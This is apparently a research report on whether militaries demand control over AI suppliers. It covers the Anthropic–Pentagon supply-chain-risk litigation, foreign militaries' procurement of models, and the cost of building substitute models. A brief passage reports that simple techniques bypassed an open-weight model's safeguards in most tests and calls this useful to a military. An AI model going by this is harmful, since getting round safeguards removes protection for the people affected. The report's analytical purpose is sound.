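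Anthropic replied that it had no remote switch. The majority answered that the danger lay in future versions, because the company shapes each one through training and the department cannot keep using models "trapped in amber". Lin had answered the same argument by noting that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides when to install it. The majority took less comfort from this than Lin did. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that at the oral argument in May, Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" and Katsas had worried that "the model is still unpredictable".

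The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. It agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that the department had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term. It also found that the department could make "a clean break" without first examining every possible use of Claude by every large contractor. Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" of AI models that shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail, according to Reuters. He left it to the president and the secretary to balance that risk against others.

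The two rulings are compatible on what the laws mean. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about section 3252, which has a narrower definition. The rulings conflict on motive. Both courts had Michael's memorandum and the history of the talks before them, but one saw punishment for criticism and the other saw a contract dispute.

### The dissent and the request for a rehearing

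Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the word "manipulate" appears in the 2018 law beside phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that it refers only to deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. In the passages that Bot Mutiny quotes, she wrote that Congress had not meant the law to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that Anthropic did meet the definition, but this is apparently a mistake, since it would mean she agreed with the majority on the point over which she dissented.

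Henderson also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. The warning could apply to OpenAI, which by its own account runs software that can block requests on the Pentagon's classified service. The majority's reading seems broad enough to cover that software too, since it applies to a supplier that can deny a function, even if the supplier has been open about it.

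On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticised the panel for relying on a dictionary in key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words pointed to a different kind of threat. The request was apparently still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The 2018 designation stands, so Claude remains barred from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's ruling blocks Trump's wider ban, so civilian agencies can buy from Anthropic.

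### The move to other suppliers

Hegseth had told Amodei that the department had plenty of other vendors, and he was eventually proved right. But the move off Claude took time, and was about 90 percent complete by 10 September. For much of the half-year after the designation, the military was fighting a war using a product it had labelled a security risk, apparently under the terms it had called intolerable. Anthropic pointed out in its emergency motion that the department was requiring the company to keep supplying Claude while forbidding contractors to use it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

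The government can reasonably answer that an orderly exit is safer than a sudden one. But the delay also shows that a military can accept an unwelcome limit for months when the alternative is losing a capability.

Michael later said that relying on one model was a mistake with or without the dispute, which is a different complaint from the one in his memorandum. Even a supplier that set no limits could go bankrupt or suffer a cyberattack. Having several suppliers protects the Pentagon against those risks as well as against a supplier's veto.

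### Anthropic's Mythos

The government kept some ties with Anthropic. On 7 April, the day before the D.C. Circuit refused to pause the designation, Anthropic announced a project to use a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials from several agencies, and it later gave government partners access. It also committed resources to securing critical software, at no cost to national security customers. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports from about that time, cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use the model, and the National Security Agency (NSA) and NASA were beginning to deploy it.

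The NSA, unlike NASA, is part of the Pentagon. If the reports are right, part of the department adopted a new Anthropic model within weeks of Hegseth's finding that the company's products endangered the department's systems. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain this. Finding flaws in software may not involve either of the disputed limits, so nobody had to worry about a veto. Or the NSA may have wanted the model badly enough to overlook the dispute.

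The reports describe only the start of the deployments, so they cannot show how much either agency came to rely on Mythos. But they suggest the government's distrust varied with the task. An agency might likewise use an international supplier's model to defend its networks while refusing to plan strikes with it.

### What the case suggests about an international supplier

For premise 2, it matters how much of the Pentagon's behaviour came from a demand for control and how much from anger at Anthropic. The department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions in the autumn of 2025, before Amodei's essay, the press reports and the Maduro raid, so that demand cannot have been retaliation for any of them, even if the later punishment was. Both courts also accepted that the department wanted the clause and that Anthropic refused it. The demand is therefore good evidence that the Pentagon, under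 its present leaders, will not willingly buy a frontier model for general military use if the supplier can rule out lawful operations.

The designation is much weaker evidence. Its severity might reflect how highly the Pentagon values authority over use, or a wish to make an example of a company whose politics the president disliked. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers filed a brief on Anthropic's side, so not everyone who had run the armed forces supported the designation. The government had also worked within the two limits since 2024, and a later administration might do so again. Judging by Michael's email of 4 March, even the present administration might have accepted some compromise, though the draft clauses he thought were so close to being agreed might have left Anthropic with very little.

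OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon also limits surveillance and autonomous weapons, but its limits mostly follow existing American law and policy, whereas Michael complained that Anthropic's terms went "beyond what is in the law". An internationally governed supplier would probably have more trouble on this point than Anthropic did, because its rules would come from an agreement among several states and would be unlikely to match American law. If it supplied AI only for civilian purposes, it would rule out nearly everything the Pentagon wants to do, while Anthropic ruled out two uses.

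Hegseth complained of "unelected tech executives" deciding matters that belong to the president and the public. An international AI project would answer to governments, and the United States might have a large say in it, which would weaken this objection about democratic accountability. But if other members could outvote the United States, they could still veto military uses of the project's AI.

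The government would also have less power over an international supplier. Anthropic is an American company, and it told the court that the full set of measures could cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026. More than a hundred of its corporate customers had contacted it with worries about the designation. An international body with its staff and computers abroad would have less to fear from an American ban, and Washington could not easily use the Defense Production Act to compel it. A military that expects little leverage in a dispute has more reason to avoid depending on the supplier. American law might also make it easy to exclude such a body, because the D.C. Circuit's reading of "any person" would seem to include an international organisation, even one that published its restrictions openly.

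The Pentagon could insist on its terms because it had other suppliers, whereas the joint civilian projects described earlier are meant to have no serious competitor. A military facing a single supplier with unwelcome rules would have to accept them, force the supplier to change them or build its own model. The Pentagon never had to make that choice over Claude. The closest evidence of what it would do is Hegseth's threat, when he considered keeping Claude, to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

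## What other countries' militaries buy and build

The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use" could reflect one administration's views, or the bargaining power of a country that is home to most leading developers. If other armed forces want similar control, premise 2 applies to militaries in general. Their purchases are better evidence of whether they want that control than their use of the word "sovereign".

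Some militaries use a model from their own country. Others run a foreign model on their own machines, or rely on a service that a foreign company runs or maintains. Reliance on a foreign service is strong evidence against premise 2 only where the military had a good domestic alternative.

### France and Mistral

France's armed forces ministry chose a French AI developer, although France could buy American models. In May 2024 the ministry created a defence AI agency, AMIAD, to turn experiments into tools the forces can use. In March 2025 AMIAD signed a first agreement with Mistral AI, a Paris company that trains general-purpose models. Under the agreement, the two would do joint research on subjects such as robotics and models that run on board military equipment, and Mistral would adapt some products for French defence. The aim was leadership and technological sovereignty for French defence,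 according to the Ministère des Armées' *Inauguration par le ministre des Armées du pôle recherche de l'Agence ministérielle* (2025).

France's armed forces ministry then awarded Mistral AI a framework agreement in December 2025. Marchandon (2026), in *France's armed forces ministry awards Mistral AI framework agreement*, reports that it is open to the armed forces, the ministry's directorates and attached bodies such as the Atomic Energy Commission, which designs France's nuclear warheads. Mistral said its products would run "on France's own infrastructure" and that it would fine-tune models on defence data. Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making* reports that the agreement lasts three years and that its value is undisclosed.

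France gets continuity and secrecy by running the models on its own machines. It is less clear whether AMIAD may retrain the models without Mistral's help, or whether Mistral forbids any uses. France still depends on Mistral for new versions, but it can put more pressure on a company in Paris than on one in San Francisco.

*Un véritable changement de paradigme* (Thierry, 2026) describes uses ranging from drafting arms contracts to planning naval missions and running Pendragon, a robotics unit. Army Recognition expects the army to benefit first in staff work, such as translating manuals, searching maintenance records and summarising field reports. As with GenAI.mil, most of this work probably doesn't need the newest model, so France can insist on a domestic supplier for it without giving up much. France would give up more by doing the same for planning operations if Mistral's models were well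 behind the best American ones.

French officials define control more broadly than Hegseth, who mainly wanted suppliers to stop limiting what the military did with their products. The Ministère des Armées also wants to understand the products well enough to build some of its own. AMIAD's director, Bertrand Rondepierre, told an interviewer for the ministry that sovereignty requires "mastery of the technologies, through people who also know how to develop them". The agency planned to employ 300 people by 2026, and three quarters of its jobs are technical. In its AI strategy, the ministry says it wants to control data storage, models and computing capacity. It has also declared defence AI an essential security interest and wants full control of it from design to deployment, according to AASSDN, an association of French intelligence veterans.

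France set aside €130 million for defence AI in 2024 and plans to double that by the end of its current military spending law. That budget could pay for adapting and running models, but probably not for training a leading one from scratch. The French state therefore relies on Mistral, and on Mistral's commercial customers and investors, for training, the most expensive part of the work.

### Arcadia, and how far France shares control

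France is also building Arcadia, a command and control system meant as an alternative to large American companies' products. According to Boursorama's *IA de défense* (2026), the chief of the defence staff said in October 2026 that control of data would be central to sovereignty and that France could not rely on China or the United States for it. He was describing a general policy and did not mention Anthropic.

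The ministry wants to avoid being locked in by French companies too. La Lettre's *Les armées durcissent les règles d'accès à leurs marchés* (2026) reports that its procurement agency is rewriting contract clauses to require open systems that can take AI from start-ups and from AMIAD. Hegseth gave a similar order for modular designs in January. Although the two ministries disagree about American technology, they are protecting themselves against their suppliers in much the same way, by making each one replaceable.

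Arcadia also shows how hard it is to combine national control with international funding. France sought European Union money for the project but didn't get it. The bidders included about ten manufacturers from several countries, but for now Brussels considers the project too typically French, according to La Lettre's *How France's military AI programme came unstuck in Brussels* (2026). Other European states may reasonably hesitate to pay for a system that would leave them dependent on Paris instead of Washington. With an internationally governed supplier, rules that reassured the other members would leave France with less control than it has over Mistral.

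France works with allies on military AI where it gives up little control by doing so. Le Monde Informatique's *Rennes va accueillir un centre international dédié à l’IA de défense* (2026) reports plans for a centre in Rennes, due to open in summer 2027, where several allied countries will develop and evaluate military AI systems and make them work together. Allies can share test methods and technical standards while each keeps its own model.

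Even France controls only part of the technology. The American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise and the French telecoms company Orange won the contract to build Asgard, the ministry's classified AI supercomputer. Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *Palantir, cloud et IA militaire, les nouvelles dépendances de la défense française* treats dependence on the United States for software, cloud services and AI as a central question for the French forces' freedom of action. A French model running on an American-designed computer is harder to cut off than a hosted American model, because the computer keeps working after delivery. But France would need American cooperation, or a very different kind of computer, to replace that computer with a better one.

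### China's use of domestic models

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes many of its requests to suppliers, and American researchers have used them to study which models it wants. In late 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found that the PLA had posted dozens of notices in the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek, a family of Chinese models with openly available weights. These were a tiny share of the total, since the PLA's procurement site posts around 25,000 notices a day.

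McFaul and Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), draw on thousands of AI-related notices from three years in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. They found requests for models made by DeepSeek, Alibaba, iFlytek and other companies. In August 2025 one unit asked for a DeepSeek system to translate, extract information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another notice called for DeepSeek in a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles, and a third for its use in propaganda and "psychological attack".

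Later notices name more models and give more detail about where they must run. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes a report in which two US House committees collected several of these notices. In October 2024, the military sought Zhipu's GLM models for an office network, where it could adapt them. In May 2026, it required DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax to work entirely on a military network without internet access. Staff would use them to write software and build agents. In July, it specified DeepSeek for a cyber training ground and, in a separate notice, sought DeepSeek or Qwen to run locally and help with medical records.

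Open-weight models suit these requirements well. The same House inquiry looked at American companies that use Chinese models, and Airbnb and DoorDash both said they had never paid a Chinese developer or signed a commercial agreement with one. A military could also use a model without paying or contracting with its developer, so a notice that names DeepSeek is poor evidence that DeepSeek itself is a defence contractor.

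Some Chinese developers may help the military directly. A US State Department spokesperson said DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations, according to Taipei Times (2025). The House committees reported that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence unit had visited Zhipu's headquarters several times. From this they inferred, with moderate confidence, that Zhipu and the unit had a line of contact, but they did not report what the visitors discussed. The PLA already has the developers' model weights, so direct help would mostly provide updates and expertise.

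Private companies won most of the contracts for DeepSeek tools that the Jamestown Foundation examined. One of the biggest went to 100 Trust, a company in Shanxi province that builds its computers mainly around Huawei processors and advertises domestic components. State-owned enterprises and military research institutes still lead in AI contracts overall. They made up 11 of the 15 biggest winners in CSET's study of 2,857 contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The two findings are compatible because CSET counted every kind of AI, and most of that period came before the PLA's rush to adopt DeepSeek. They suggest that the PLA goes outside its usual suppliers for language models, much as the Pentagon did.

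PLA writers present DeepSeek as a step towards "algorithmic sovereignty". They value it because it can run on less advanced Chinese chips, which reduces dependence on Western supply chains, and because smaller versions could keep working on a drone after jamming has cut its connection. The second reason would apply to any model running on the device, whatever its country of origin. PLA researchers also make large claims for DeepSeek's efficiency, but many of them are arguing for its adoption. Recorded Future's *Artificial Eyes* warns that organisations which develop or sell such tools have an incentive to exaggerate.

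Other PLA researchers are sceptical. Experts at an artillery and air defence academy found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles. They considered V3 more suitable, but it reasoned less deeply and sometimes proposed dangerous tactics, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Some analysts worry that open-source components could expose code or let an adversary manipulate the system. So even if the PLA runs a domestic model on its own machines, it still faces the problem American judges discussed in Anthropic's case, of whether a military can trust the model's behaviour.

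### Foreign models and chips in the PLA

China's military has had little chance to buy foreign AI. OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to it, and the US government restricts its access to advanced chips. So although China looks like the strongest case for premise 2, its military hasn't shown that it would refuse a foreign service if it could buy one.

Before DeepSeek, parts of the PLA were evidently willing to start from an American model when a good one was available, at least for research. In June 2024 researchers from its Academy of Military Science and two civilian universities described how they had used Meta's Llama to build a model for military intelligence from public sources. Recorded Future judges it very likely that the PLA and Chinese defence companies have built intelligence tools from both domestic and foreign models, including Meta's and OpenAI's. Some Chinese researchers at a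 police university objected to American models on political grounds, warning that ChatGPT might carry "Western capitalist values" into intelligence work.

Other countries' militaries could also use American models to train their own systems without depending on an American supplier. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports on a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found that military researchers had used outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models to train domestic systems. If Anthropic later blocked the researchers' accounts, they would lose a source of improvement, but the systems they had already trained would still work, so the company could not stop a military operation by cutting off access.

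The PLA's requests for chips fit this pattern too. In May 2025 one of its laboratories asked for 16 Nvidia H100 processors, whose export to China the United States restricts, for research using DeepSeek and Qwen. A notice from July 2025 specified a server with Nvidia's H20 chips. McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, although many notices in their collection require domestic technology. The requests show that parts of the PLA were willing to risk using American chips, although Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had argued that the PLA "simply can't rely" on them. They do not show how many chips the PLA received, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot assess the scale of use.

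So the PLA avoids foreign control more consistently than foreign technology. Once it has Llama weights, model outputs or Nvidia chips, it can keep using them even if the supplier objects. An international project that released its weights, or let outsiders query its models freely, might therefore supply the PLA whether or not China had a seat on its board.

### Britain, Germany and NATO

Britain depends much more on American companies. The Ministry of Defence gets Anthropic's models mainly through Palantir, according to University of Oxford (2026). When Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, Britain faced possible consequences from the dispute, even though the ministry had not broken Anthropic's rules and Anthropic had not refused it anything. Allied users did not know when Washington might require the models to be replaced, or who would pay for it.

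In September 2025 Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a £400 million contract with Google for what it called a sovereign cloud. "Sovereign" mostly referred to where the data would be stored and who could access it, so Britain would still need an American company for updates and, if it used Google's models, for new versions. Google DeepMind, one of the world's leading AI laboratories, has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American, so the British military has expertise nearby without a model of its own.

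Germany combines foreign infrastructure with domestic military software. In 2025 BWI, the company that runs the German forces' information technology, chose Google to supply a private cloud that would run in BWI's data centres without an internet connection. If Google withdrew, BWI should be able to keep such a system running for some time, although the software would become outdated. Helsing, a Munich company, makes AI for drones and combat aircraft. It builds specialised military systems rather than frontier models, and in 2025 it announced a partnership with the French company Mistral to develop models for defence. If the German military wanted a European frontier model, it would probably have to get one from France.

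NATO has also bought American products, although several of its members have large technology industries. In March 2025 its communications agency bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for the command that runs NATO operations. The purchase took six months from the statement of requirements, which is very fast for an alliance. In November 2025 the agency chose an isolated Google cloud for a training and analysis centre. An isolated cloud can work without a link to Google, so these systems do not make NATO entirely dependent on their suppliers. But NATO accepted long-term dependence on American companies for support and improvements when building its own systems would have taken much longer.

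These purchases suggest that militaries do not generally demand full sovereign control. Britain and Germany are rich and technically capable, and NATO's members could together have paid for almost any alternative, but all three buyers chose speed and quality over independence. However, they bought from companies in an allied country, and most of the contracts came before the Anthropic dispute showed how quickly the US government might act against one of its own suppliers.

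### Israel, Canada and South Korea

Israel's Unit 8200 has used both foreign services and its own model. In March 2025 the unit was storing intercepted calls on Microsoft's cloud, and the Guardian reported that month that it was also training a language model on a very large collection of intercepted Arabic communications. No commercial developer could have trained on that material without seeing some of Israel's most sensitive intelligence. But Microsoft or Amazon could provide storage more cheaply and quickly than the unit could itself. Unit 8200 seems to have decided for each task how much to spend on keeping control.

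Canada and South Korea have domestic developers their armed forces could turn to, but there is less public evidence of what those forces want. In August 2025, Canada signed an agreement with Cohere, a Toronto developer, on using AI in public services. That year, South Korea began funding teams to build domestic foundation models, which are general-purpose models that others can adapt. Both programmes began with civilian aims, such as better public services and a stronger industry. They would make it easier for each country's military to buy domestic models later, but they are weak evidence that either military would turn down an American one.

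### The lessons allies drew

In *The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic for opposing killer robots. Europe must respond*, Goutbeek (2026) called Hegseth's treatment of Anthropic a dangerous precedent for European security. Marc De Vos, co-head of the Brussels think tank Itinera, told governments outside the United States, "You have to control your own technology." He thought Trump would like American companies to be able to limit what other countries did in war, as long as they could not limit the United States.

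Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, was less sure that Europe would seek independence. She suggested in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals* (Ball, 2026) that governments might all invest in military language models, probably American ones, because nobody wants to fall behind. They might instead try to agree on rules for military AI, or do both. The British and NATO purchases make her first prediction plausible.

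These views came from universities and think tanks. French officials reacted most clearly later, to a different American decision. In mid-2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, according to Theatrum Belli, a French website on military affairs. A parliamentary inquiry into France's digital dependence was then under way, and its report treated the order as proof that a general cut-off was a real possibility. The inquiry had also heard from an International Criminal Court judge who had suddenly lost access to many digital services and card payments. The court has since begun moving to a German open-source office suite.

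Roland Lescure, the French minister for the economy and digital sovereignty, told the Assemblée nationale that the order on Mythos was a thunderclap but might backfire on the Americans. A supplier that shuts out foreign customers gives them a reason to pay for a competitor. The order had nothing to do with how French users behaved, so it is more like the American pause in intelligence sharing with Ukraine than like Anthropic's two limits.

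The Pentagon worried that a company would stop the American government from doing something lawful. An ally that buys from the same company has to worry about both the company and the American government, and it has little influence over either. The "any lawful use" clause would address only the risk from the company. French officials have responded mainly to the risk from Washington, which an international supplier could in principle reduce by spreading authority among several states.

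Chinese commentators with links to the state presented the dispute as a sign of structural instability in American AI, according to the University of Oxford commentary. Beijing encourages civilian companies and the military to share technology, and it can press a domestic developer to cooperate without a public lawsuit. PLA users have less need for such pressure when they can use open-weight models, which they can run without the developer's cooperation.

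### What predicts the choice

The table sorts the better-documented cases into the three groups. Some appear twice because a military can treat a language model differently from the cloud it runs on.

| Buyer | Own model | Foreign model or software on own machines | Foreign service |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, on national infrastructure | American components in its computers | Some American software and cloud services |
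| China | DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and others, often on isolated networks | Llama in military research | Queries to American models, to train domestic ones |
| Britain | None known at the frontier | Unclear | Anthropic's models through Palantir |
| Germany | Helsing for specialised systems | Google's isolated cloud | Unclear |
| NATO | None | Google's isolated cloud | Palantir's Maven, with continuing support |
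| Israel | Unit 8200's Arabic model | Unclear | Microsoft's cloud, then reportedly Amazon's |

Wealth does not explain the differences very well. Britain's economy is about the size of France's and Germany's is larger, yet of the three only France has a broad agreement with a domestic developer of general-purpose models. Such a developer probably needs money to exist, but a rich state can still decide that its money is better spent buying from abroad.

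An alliance with the United States lets a military buy American services. Britain and NATO can buy Palantir's products, while the PLA is limited to what it can download, copy or obtain through intermediaries. Alliance alone doesn't determine the choice, however, since France is also a NATO member and has chosen differently.

In this small set of countries, having a capable domestic developer best predicts whether a military uses domestic models. France has Mistral and China has several leading open-weight developers, and both militaries use domestic models widely or are trying to. Britain has no comparable developer under British ownership and relies on American ones. Israel fits the pattern less well, because Unit 8200 built a model itself for a task that needed secret data.

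It is unclear whether France signed the contract mainly to gain military control or to support its AI industry. French governments wanted military independence long before Mistral existed, but the contract also gives a French company a large customer, and Army Recognition reads it partly as an attempt to build a domestic AI industry inside defence planning. If industrial policy was the main motive, the contract is weaker evidence of a military demand for control. The agreement's requirement for national infrastructure still suggests that control mattered, because France could have supported Mistral by buying a hosted service from it.

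Premise 2 therefore holds only in a weaker form outside the United States. Militaries seem to prefer control almost everywhere, but they insist on it mainly when a domestic supplier can give them something good enough, or when nobody else will sell to them. Britain and others in its position would give up less control than the United States, China or France by turning to an internationally governed supplier, and might gain a vote that they do not have in Washington. The United States and China are also the countries whose military competition a joint civilian project would most need to restrain.

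## When a military would build its own model

France and China could insist on control because each had a domestic developer good enough to buy from. Premise 4 is that militaries can build substitutes, but most countries would first have to find the money, chips and staff. How hard that is depends on what counts as building. Almost any state can afford to adapt an open-weight model. Commissioning a national company, taking over a model that a domestic developer has already made, and training one from scratch cost progressively more, roughly in that order, and very few states can afford the last.

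### Adapting an open-weight model

Open-weight models are usually free to download, so the military pays mainly for chips, testing and staff to fine-tune the model on its own material. Roodman (2026) estimates in *The plunging price of thought* that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a military satisfied with last year's performance can get it for less than a tenth of last year's price.

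*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes the score of the best open-weight model and counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. An American or allied force that refused to run Chinese weights would therefore be about six months behind rather than three. It would also fall further behind for as long as it kept the same model. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since.

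Other tests mostly give longer lags than Kimi's. At the research group Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found that average on a general index for the months since January. On cyber skills, which matter more to a military, Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, half a year or more behind. The British government's AI Security Institute tested slightly older models and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

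The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models on 17 benchmarks and puts the lag at 4 to 6 months on public ones and 8 to 10 on private ones. Developers can prepare their models for a public test, even unintentionally, but not for one they have never seen. A military's own tasks are more like the private tests, so the longer figure may be closer to what its staff would experience.

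A military that built its own model this way would have little trouble with refusals. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and present this as a danger, but it would be useful to a military.

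Installing the model might take weeks, and approving it would probably take longer, judging by the Pentagon's slow additions to GenAI.mil.

The military would also depend on others continuing to release good models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability. It also depends on politics. Washington debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026).

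### Commissioning a national company

Two Chinese developers disclosed their spending when they listed shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, which gives some idea of what a national company would cost. Denain and Wu (2026) report in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that, over roughly a year ending in 2025, Z.ai spent $216 million on computing for research and development and MiniMax $141 million. These sums leave out salaries, and Z.ai's later models, including GLM-5.3, probably cost more. Even so, the figures suggest that, at least until recently, a company could stay within a year of the frontier by spending well under a billion dollars a year on computing.

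Only a small part of this money pays for the training run that produces the finished model. The share was about 12 percent at Z.ai, 23 percent at MiniMax and 10 percent at OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. Most of the rest went to experiments, artificial training data and models the companies never released.

A follower might skip many experiments by learning from the leaders' papers, from rumours or from their models' outputs. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. If followers save computing this way, the final training run should take a larger share of their research computing than it does at OpenAI. This is true of MiniMax but not of Z.ai, so Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive. If the saving is real, a national company is cheap partly because it can learn from the leading developers' work. It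 would have to pay for more of its own experiments if those developers found a way to prevent this.

The delay depends mostly on whether a suitable company already exists. France moved from its first agreement with Mistral to a broad contract in nine months, but Mistral had already spent years training models. Abecassis and colleagues expect national champions in mid-sized countries to stay behind the frontier, because each country duplicates the others' infrastructure. They add that a national champion may need so much foreign investment that its country gains only partial sovereignty.

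### Taking over a domestic developer's model

A state with a frontier developer on its territory could compel the company to hand over a model, as Hegseth threatened to do with Claude. The military would then have no lag on the first day, and it might be ahead of the public frontier if it took an unreleased model.

The cost of a requisition depends on how much the state takes. A copy of the weights might cost little more than compensation and the chips to run it, but it would become outdated, as a downloaded model does. To get the next version, the state would also need the developer's staff and computing. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Much of that presumably serves paying customers, whose fees would still cover that part if they stayed. But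 customers can leave a company that works under government orders, and researchers can resign. A requisition could therefore cost less than a national company or far more than a new training programme.

Courts could slow the process, as one court did with the Pentagon's measures against Anthropic. The United States and China, which have developers at or near the frontier, could take this route, and perhaps France could at a lower level of capability.

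### Training from scratch

Abecassis and colleagues started from an estimated cost of $480 million for the leading training run of 2025, xAI's Grok 4. They multiplied it by 2.4 for each later year, the average annual growth from 2016 to 2024, and got $1.1 billion for 2026 and $6.6 billion for 2028. They used the same method for the cost of the cluster of machines a leading developer trains on, with growth of 1.9 times a year, and got $5.7 billion for 2026 and $20.6 billion for 2028.

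These are simple extrapolations, and Abecassis and colleagues warn readers to treat them with caution. So far, the projection for 2026 may be slightly high. Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that, as of July, the most expensive run in Epoch AI's database was still in the hundreds of millions of 2023 dollars. However, the database may be missing some recent models, because developers seldom disclose their costs.

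Many defence ministries could afford a $1.1 billion training run. Switzerland would have had to add roughly that much to keep six F-35s in its order. But the figure covers only one run and excludes staff and experiments. Staff accounted for 29 to 49 percent of development costs in a 2024 study by Epoch AI. If a state needed as many experiments as OpenAI did in 2024, the bill for 2026 would be about $11 billion. A state that had to build its own data centre would pay even more, since a one-gigawatt data centre needs $38 billion up front.

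Chips are also unevenly distributed. In late 2025, Abecassis and colleagues put the American share of the world's AI computing power at about 75 percent, China's at 15 percent and the European Union's at 5 percent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report a newer count in *The Epoch Brief*, which tracks where chips have gone since 2022 and puts the American share at 72 percent and China's at about 10 percent. The two counts use different methods, so China's lower figure does not necessarily mean that its share has fallen. The American share may still be rising, since 78 percent of the computing power added in the first half of 2026 went to the United States, according to the Taiwanese journalist 何 (2026) in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

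By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI alone was using 10 to 15 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, two or three times the share of the whole European Union. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that world capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. A country would have had to more than triple its computing power every year just to keep its share.

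Computing power alone doesn't determine how good a state's models are, though. China has perhaps a tenth of it, yet the best Chinese open-weight model is three months behind. Abecassis and colleagues think Meta, despite having plenty of chips, struggled to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers. A state that began now might need two years or more to build a cluster and hire a team, and its first model could easily be worse than one it could have downloaded. For mid-sized countries, Abecassis and colleagues conclude that staying at the frontier alone would take something like a war economy, which would be politically untenable.

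Premise 4 is therefore true of the United States and China by any of the four routes. A few other countries can commission a model that is some months behind, and the rest can adapt someone else's.

### A rule for keeping a substitute in reserve

Being able to build a substitute does not make it worth the money. Suppose a state has a supplier that it mostly trusts, and is considering whether to keep a model of its own in reserve. Let p be the chance in any year that the supplier refuses it in a crisis. L is the loss it would then suffer without a substitute, q is the share of that loss that its own weaker model would avert, and C is the yearly cost of keeping that model ready. On average, the reserve pays for itself if

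p × q × L > C

The following numbers are invented. If p is 2 percent, L is $500 billion and q is 0.5, the left side is 0.02 × 0.5 × $500 billion, or $5 billion a year. If the state keeps its model current with one leading training run a year, the reserve is worth having at the cost projected for 2026 but not for 2028. The last column of the table shows how likely a refusal would have to be for the reserve to break even, with q and L unchanged.

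| Year | Projected leading training run | Break-even yearly chance of refusal (invented q and L) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $0.5 billion | 0.2% |
| 2026 | $1.1 billion | 0.4% |
| 2027 | $2.8 billion | 1.1% |
| 2028 | $6.6 billion | 2.6% |

The result is very sensitive to C. If C is $11 billion, covering a training run and its experiments, training from scratch would already cost more than it is worth in 2026. It might still be worthwhile for a state that could copy the leaders' methods.

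The rule also compares the substitute with having nothing, but the real alternative is usually a cheaper substitute. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an adapted open-weight model costs $200 million a year and averts 40 percent of the loss, a benefit worth $4 billion a year. Training from scratch would avert another 10 percent, worth $1 billion, which is barely more than the extra cost of the run in 2026 and much less than the extra cost in 2027. Good open-weight models therefore make a reserve more attractive and a national training programme less so.

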